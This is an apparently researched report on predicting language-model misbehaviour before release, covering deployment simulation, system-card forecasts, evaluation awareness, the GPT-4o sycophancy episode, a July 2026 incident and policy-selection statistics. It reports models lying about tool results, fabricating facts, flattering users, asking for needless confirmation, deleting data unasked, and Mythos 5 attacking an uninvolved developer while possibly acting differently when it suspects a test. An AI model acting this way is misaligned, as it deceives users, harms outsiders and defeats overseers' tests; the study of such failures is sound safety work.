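Before releasing a model, companies usually test it on prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour. These tests show how a model can fail, but the prompts are unusually difficult, so the failure rate says little about ordinary use. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in their paper and the company summarises in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), starts from ordinary conversations instead:

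1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a language model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another, with fixed instructions, flag the known kinds.
5. Freeze the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
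6. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

The simulation covers only one reply, and the old model wrote all the assistant's earlier replies. Users might steer a conversation differently after several replies from the new model. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

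The same grader produces the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two can't reveal the grader's mistakes. A grader that missed half of all harassment would halve both rates, and they would still match.

### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. The conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The team included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

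The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. For these, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This was necessary to detect "fabricated facts", for example, because the team defined them as stating something as true when the reasoning indicates otherwise.

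The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live outcomes. The revised forecasts used GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January to predict rates in the second half of March, so they had to remain accurate over that gap. The team calculated its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

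The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. For one, they assumed the rate would stay the same as the previous model's live rate. For the other, they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They converted scores on this set into expected live rates by fitting a line for each type of disallowed content, using data from only three earlier models.

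### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
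| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its largest failure was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

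The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the challenging prompts did. Across the three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had passed every test prompt, so the test predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, which is about what chance would give.

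The team predicts whether the rate will rise or fall by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models on the same conversations. Any flaw that distorts both simulations equally cancels out. Comparing a simulated rate with a live one is a harder test because such a flaw would remain.

For that test, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of flagged replies later found:

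score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of live replies and K is the number flagged. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in the 11 of 20 categories mentioned earlier, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

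The average depends mostly on a few common behaviours because errors on them count more heavily in the score. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while it would have been much further behind without lying about tools. The registered analysis had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a copying error that favoured the simulation. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

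The simulation's forecasts scored better than the challenging-prompts forecasts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation because they found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Why a high correlation was not enough

Most of the correlation of 0.91 arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000, for reasoning that it was being tested, to 322 per 100,000, for fabricated facts. Because the rates span a factor of almost 150, forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two and still correlate strongly with them.

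Forecasting no change from the previous model's rates is almost as accurate as running the simulation. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the live rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The median errors are factors of 1.47 and 1.53 respectively. The correlation mainly shows that the simulation can tell common misbehaviour from rare, and OpenAI already knew from the previous release which kinds were common.

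OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of these 11 cases, but in only 3 of the other 9. Focusing on these large changes favours the simulation, because it selects the cases where a no-change forecast was bound to be wrong, and nobody can identify those cases before release.

A team deciding whether to release a model can only see which behaviours the simulation predicts will change a lot. Based on the paper's rounded rates, the simulation predicted that eight behaviours would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's live rate. It got the direction right for five of them, and for four it was closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change would have been. On this evidence, a large predicted change is a good reason to investigate a behaviour, but the predicted rate itself is a weak basis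 for planning.

### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations after the release to find out how much of the error came from the simulated environment and how much from changes in people's conversations.

If replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives a different rate from live use, the difference must come from the simulated environment or chance. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves more often on its own conversations than on GPT-5.2's in the same simulation, the conversations must have changed. The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If the environment makes the rate three times too low and the old conversations make it twice too high, the forecast will be only 1.5 times too low.

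The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight to the error in the calculator hacking forecast. Chance can't explain that error. If the team replayed all of its roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was based on about three flagged replies, but at the live rate there would have been about 70.

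Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this mismatch. Engineers can fix a fault like this more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. But the fix changes the forecasting method, so the old results don't show how accurate it is now.

Changes in conversations mattered less in this test but weren't negligible. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also altered its instructions to the models during these periods, so users were not the only source of variation. The researchers conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

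### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it acts on things outside the conversation. It may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. A test often cannot recreate all of those systems as they were, and letting an unreleased model use the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data or leaked secrets.

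Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the invented responses realistic, they gave the second model four aids:

- the record of what happened in the original task, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
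- a database of past tool requests and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The team measured realism by showing another model, the judge, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% is no better than chance. The team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge.

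A realistic simulation can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. If an agent tends to break rules after a particular kind of network failure, a simulator that rarely produces such failures will make the agent look safer than it is, even if each simulated response is believable. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use by employees, which is better evidence than realism that the simulation can predict the rate. OpenAI says the rates matched "just about, within error bars".

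### Forecasts in OpenAI's safety reports

OpenAI now includes forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies would potentially break OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases".

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), does not report how accurate those forecasts were, because OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to check them fairly. The harassment forecast for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the forecast for GPT-5.5, yet the card lists no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

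In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, rather than with live rates, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel out. For ChatGPT, it predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing many categories. So up to about one in ten categories with no real change could pass the test.

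The simulation of coding agents came closer to being checked against live use. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored its employees' use of the model and saw increases "of similar magnitude". This supports the predicted direction, but the card doesn't give the live rates needed to measure how accurate the forecast was. Some of the replayed tasks also came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast used data from a nearly identical model.

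OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) instead forecasts a decrease in serious misbehaviour. In simulations of the same 54,218 coding tasks, the grader flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. References to being tested also appeared more often in its reasoning, which makes the lower count harder to interpret. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the figures don't directly predict how safe the model will be for the public.

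### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Independent researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversations that were two to three years old therefore gave a useful signal, but one too weak to settle a close comparison between two models.

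In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and live rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate, so a WildChat estimate of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a live rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The forecasts were worst for behaviours that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these behaviours than for the rest, but the size of the gap is unclear. Most misaligned behaviours belong to this group, and the average error they report for all misaligned behaviours is 3.6, which is hard to reconcile with so large a gap.

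Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without reading the model's reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. But OpenAI has no access to the other companies' private conversations, so the study couldn't check whether either test predicts how often those companies' models misbehave in use. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's own models, although using an older OpenAI model as the judge gave nearly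 the same ranking.

### Misbehaviour too rare to sample

No replay can measure a behaviour that never occurs in it. If a behaviour has rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of replies, a replay of n conversations has a 95% chance of catching it when p is about 3/n. A replay of 100,000 conversations will probably catch a behaviour that occurs 3 times in 100,000 replies, but could easily miss one that occurs once in a million.

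Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure, and raising that chance to 95% would require replaying 30 million. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would produce 100 of these failures daily.

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more examples than detecting it. With k flagged replies, the estimated rate is typically off by about 1/√k of the rate due to chance, which is 50% for four replies and 10% for a hundred. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

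The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The team assumed that its automated search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 live replies, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live conversations. If the assumption holds, any new behaviour was therefore probably rarer than 2.86 per 100,000. The evidence for the assumption is one retrospective success, in which the search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation before the release of GPT-5.1, the model with which it first appeared. The GPT-5.4 forecast later showed that detecting the behaviour did not make its rate predictable.

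Rarer failures can be studied by replaying more of the conversations in which they are likely and then correcting for the uneven sample, as in importance sampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about a dangerous subject, and a failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. Its overall rate is one in 10 million. Replaying a million dangerous conversations would produce about 100 failures, and dividing the failure rate in that sample by 1,000 would give the right overall rate. The estimate would be too low if the failure also occurred in conversations that nobody had marked as dangerous. Williams and colleagues suggested this approach for future versions but didn't test it.

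*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) uses another approach, statistical extrapolation. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, even if no failure is observed, and then measures how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10 million chance of causing a failure, the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in a million chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 100 million prompts would cause a failure one time in 100.

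Such a forecast depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the data and on future prompts being like those in the sample. Neither oversampling nor extrapolation is reliable for a failure that requires something new, such as a tool the old model didn't have, because people could not have asked the old model to use it.

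## When have tests before release misjudged how language models behave in use?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update without testing it for flattery, and the updated model flattered its users. Anthropic's audits didn't reveal how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 could act, because none recreated the kind of task where it acted recklessly. Tests that use simulated users instead of people have misestimated AI agents' success rates. Models can also recognise most traditional tests, although there is less evidence that this changes their behaviour.

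### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Problems were clear by Sunday, and the company began to withdraw the update on Monday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

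OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Scores on maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process included no test for it.

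Real people used the new model in the A/B test, so it was not a forecast from old data, and it may well have measured their reactions correctly. Its main failure was that it measured whether people liked the replies, not whether the replies were good for them. The training had a similar flaw. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the test also measured approval, it could not reveal that approval was the wrong goal for training.

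A short test would also miss harm that builds up over many conversations. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself, but OpenAI suspects that the changes caused the problem in combination.

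OpenAI acknowledges that the decision to release was a second failure. It trusted good numbers over a few testers' unease. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers hadn't identified the problem and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. OpenAI published no ratings from before or after the release, so the episode can't show whether the forecast itself was wrong or how accurately a small A/B test predicts users' reactions.

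OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. It planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some updates.

### Simulated users are too cooperative

Developers often test a customer-service agent by having a second language model play the customer. τ-bench, a common benchmark of this kind, gives the simulated customer a request, such as changing an order, and automatically checks whether the agent handled it correctly.

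*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more alike than the human ones. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. The models tested as raters also often judged the agent more favourably than people did.

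Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the benchmark's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than these participants did on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Such errors can cancel out in an overall average. For example, an agent might succeed on 40% of hard tasks and 70% of moderately difficult ones with real users, but on 30% and 80% with simulated users. If the test has equal numbers of each kind of task, both averages are 55%.

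Switching the model that simulated users changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a good average score could hide poor service to particular groups.

Testing two agents with the same simulator cancels only the errors that affect both equally. If the simulated customer gives every detail in the first message, an agent that is good at asking for missing details gains little from that skill. The test could then favour an agent that does worse with real customers, much as tests on simulated students favoured a teaching policy that brought no clear gain in the classroom. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by using real users' messages, but OpenAI's version tests only the model's next reply.

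### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise when it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well only then. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, it will misbehave in only 1 of every 100,000 of them.

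Williams and colleagues applied three measures of evaluation awareness to GPT-5.2 transcripts from real use, replayed conversations and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it was being overseen.

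| Transcripts | Detector labels them a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

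The detector correctly classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts across all the traditional tests, including two others. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model might still be able to tell real conversations from replayed ones, despite the close match between them. The detector read one transcript at a time and did not have to pick the real one from a pair. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. A newer model would be continuing from an older model's replies, and it might notice the difference.

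Deliberately difficult tests can also be hard for models to recognise as tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to make its tests resemble real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that the tested models could not reliably distinguish test transcripts from real deployment data.

### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

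The detector's success shows only that the transcripts contain clues that they come from tests. A model may never check for those clues during a task, and it can recognise an exam question yet answer it exactly as it would for a pupil. In the SWE-Bench coding tests, the detector identified every transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mostly indirect. Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned testing or oversight, this seemed to influence its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. That finding relies on interpreting the model's reasoning, which may not reveal what caused its choices. UK AISI separately tested whether models would undermine AI safety research, and said it could not rule out that the models had behaved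 differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

While investigating an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, Anthropic found that the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This finding concerns only what the model says, so it doesn't show whether the model also acts differently when observed.

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the model suspects that its alignment is being tested and behaves better than usual. Tests can also make a model look too dangerous, because it may behave worse if it concludes that the people and systems around it are fake and that nobody would be harmed. Researchers encountered both problems when they tried to recreate a real incident.

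### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network. To find out what models could do, AISI deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 9 of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

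Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated character. If that mistake explained the attack, clearer evidence should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI:

1. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise.
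3. In some runs they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the responses of outside systems.
4. In others they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person or exceed its task.

After researchers added about four pieces of evidence that an attack would hurt someone, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25, so the model responded much more to an instruction than to evidence of harm. Because the researchers changed the evidence themselves, this tests the model's excuse better than its own reasoning could.

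The results also show that a model's answers about what it should do can be a poor guide to its behavior. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

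The replay reproduced the attack and the faulty reasoning, but it began after Mythos 5 had already started to act against the developer, so it measured whether a model would continue, not how often one would reach that point. The other models worked from a summary of Mythos 5's work, which may have steered them towards choices they would not have made on their own. The researchers replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust its results.

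### Two tests of the same conduct

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 entirely simulated hacking exercises in which models could attack an uninvolved outsider. Anthropic built a similar test, also entirely simulated, based on several incidents.

| | AISI: attempted the final step of an attack | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
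| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst in both tests, but the tests differ on how much better the newer models are, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, such as faking an identity. Its automated tester also tried to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Neither set of figures matches the real tests of July, in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of runs. There were only 43 runs, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and the tasks also differed.

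Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether newer models' low rates mean that the models are better aligned or better at spotting the test. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Because newer models also differ in many other ways, settling this would take an experiment that makes the same model more or less suspicious while keeping its task the same.

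A low attack rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step of the attack, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. It might attack more often where there are fewer obstacles.

The high rates are also ambiguous. In every run of Anthropic's exercise in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, the model reasoned as if the people or the whole environment were fake, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation. GPT-6 Astra attempted the final step in 32% of AISI's runs, but it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real systems.

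Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such conduct as important evidence. A model that does harm only when it thinks it is in a simulation can still do real harm if it is mistaken. Models also falsely claimed to be in a simulation during the real incidents, and OpenAI found signs that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use.

### What hard tests are for

Hard tests look for severe failures under unusual conditions, whereas rate forecasts estimate how often known failures occur in ordinary use. A hard test can measure a model's response to a dangerous situation that ordinary conversations almost never contain. The overall rate of a failure is

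rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it

Suppose a situation like the one in Anthropic's exercise arises once in a million tasks. At the rates in the table, Mythos 5 would cause severe harm about 0.8 times per million tasks, and Opus 5 about 0.3 times. For each model, a replay of a million ordinary tasks would probably contain one such case or none. Showing reliably that Mythos 5 was worse would take more than ten million tasks per model. Anthropic's exercise showed a clear difference with 150 runs per model and produced many examples of the failure that researchers could study.

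Hard tests can find only the problems their designers think to test for. Anthropic says its audits before release did not lead it to expect misconduct as severe as that in four other incidents, including one involving Mythos 5. Its earlier safety reports had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but it had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added such exercises to its tests. Similarly, OpenAI ran many checks on GPT-4o but none for sycophancy.

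The figures from hard tests also make poor forecasts. In its first search for incidents, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, or about 4 in 100,000. This rate is rough because the search covered several models and missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. The 82% for Mythos 5 comes from an exercise that put the model in the dangerous situation every time. Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise in deployment, so it can't convert the 82% into an expected rate of harm.

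## Why do policies chosen for their high estimates tend to disappoint?

The highest estimate among several policies is usually partly due to chance, so the chosen policy performs worse on average than its estimate, even if the method is unbiased for each individual policy. Researchers at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have measured this effect in ordinary A/B tests. When the estimates come from logs, importance sampling can also pick the worse of two policies most of the time, and an algorithm that searches for the highest estimate may find a policy whose high estimate is mostly error.

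### The luck in the highest estimate

Suppose a company has 20 equally good candidate policies, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.87 points too high. With 3 candidates the excess would be 0.85 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3.2. Estimates from the same log share some of their errors, which usually makes the excess smaller.

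*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The effect is weaker when the candidates' true values differ, because the best one then needs less luck to come first. Their 2007 correction gives figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values, measuring both the gaps between those values and the disappointment in standard errors.

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
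|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

For a gap of 1, the original paper put the disappointment at only 0.22. That figure matches the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option, which is not always the option chosen. Measured against the true value of the chosen option, the error is 0.54. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two errors and shows that the difference between them equals the regret, here 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. A team choosing a policy wants low regret, while a team forecasting next year's revenue needs an accurate estimate of the chosen policy's value. A correction that helps with one of these goals can do badly on the other.

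### How much to discount a high estimate

If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, a simple formula gives the right discount:

expected true difference = t² / (t² + s²) × estimated difference

The policies' true differences from the average candidate have variance t², and the estimation errors have variance s². When t = s, a policy's true difference should be about half its estimated difference, so a policy estimated to be 4 points above average should be about 2 points above it.

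If t and s are both 1 point, the highest of 20 estimates will on average be 2.64 points above the mean, while the true value of that policy will average 1.32 points above it. Choosing the policy is still worthwhile, but its estimated advantage over the mean is twice the true one. When all the candidates are equally good, t is zero and the formula removes the whole difference between the estimate and the mean. If the average candidate performs like the old policy, the formula gives a value between the estimate and a forecast of no change.

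Shrinking the estimates can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose t is 1 point, policy A has an estimate of +3 with a standard error of 2, and policy B has +1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The shrunk estimates are +0.6 for A and +1.2 for B, so B now ranks first. This matters for estimates from logs because the policies that differ most from the logging policy have the noisiest estimates, and so the best chance of ranking first by luck.

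The formula needs a value for t, which companies usually estimate from past tests. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) warns that these tests often violate the formula's assumption that their effects come from one distribution. Berman and colleagues add that t is hard to estimate from a few candidates, and that shrinkage can underrate a policy that really is far better than the rest. In their simulations, none of the corrections was best in every situation, and leaving the estimates uncorrected worked best when the true differences between policies were large.

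### Evidence from A/B testing platforms

A/B tests have no confounding and no importance weights, so they are good for measuring selection error. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) randomly split the traffic in each of 1,026 experiments into two halves. In 168 of them, the first half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1. The second half tended to show a smaller effect, especially in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. Both halves ran at the same time, so changing conditions can't explain the drop.

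Selection also made the intervals less reliable. In an analysis of 519 tests of user engagement, 95% intervals from one half of each test's data agreed with the other half 93.4% of the time, but only 80.9% of the time among the 68 tests with a p-value below 0.05. For those 68 tests, the simple formula reduced the typical error by about 14%. A version that allowed for many changes with no effect and a few with very large effects reduced it by 48%.

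Meta's data also suggest that the simple formula discounts large winners too heavily. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. On average, the simple formula's estimates were 12% closer to the repeated results than the raw estimates were, and those from a version that discounts large effects less were 21% closer. The repeats took place later, so the remaining errors may come partly from real changes in the effects.

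In *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*, Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025) studied 13,602 tests of one business outcome at Amazon and 7,761 of another. They estimated t from the earlier half of the tests and applied the formula to the later half, which reduced the estimated squared error by more than 80%. Under the formula, an 80% reduction means the error variance was four times the variance of the true effects. Some of that error arose because the evaluation based each estimate on only part of a test's data.

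The researchers also found that ranking changes by their shrunk yearly impact instead of their statistical significance, and launching the same number, raised the average estimated gain per launch by 19% to 29%.

The same luck also affects estimates of a company's overall gain from its experiments. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen showed in 2018 that adding up only the statistically significant effects can overstate this gain.

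### How an unbiased estimator can prefer the worse policy

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows that importance sampling, although unbiased, can choose the worse of two policies more often than not. In the paper's simplest example, action A always earns 0.1 and action B always earns 1. The logging policy takes A 90% of the time, so its value is 0.19. The new policy always takes B, so its value is 1.

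| The log's single entry | Probability | Estimate for the old policy | Estimate for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 1 | 10 |

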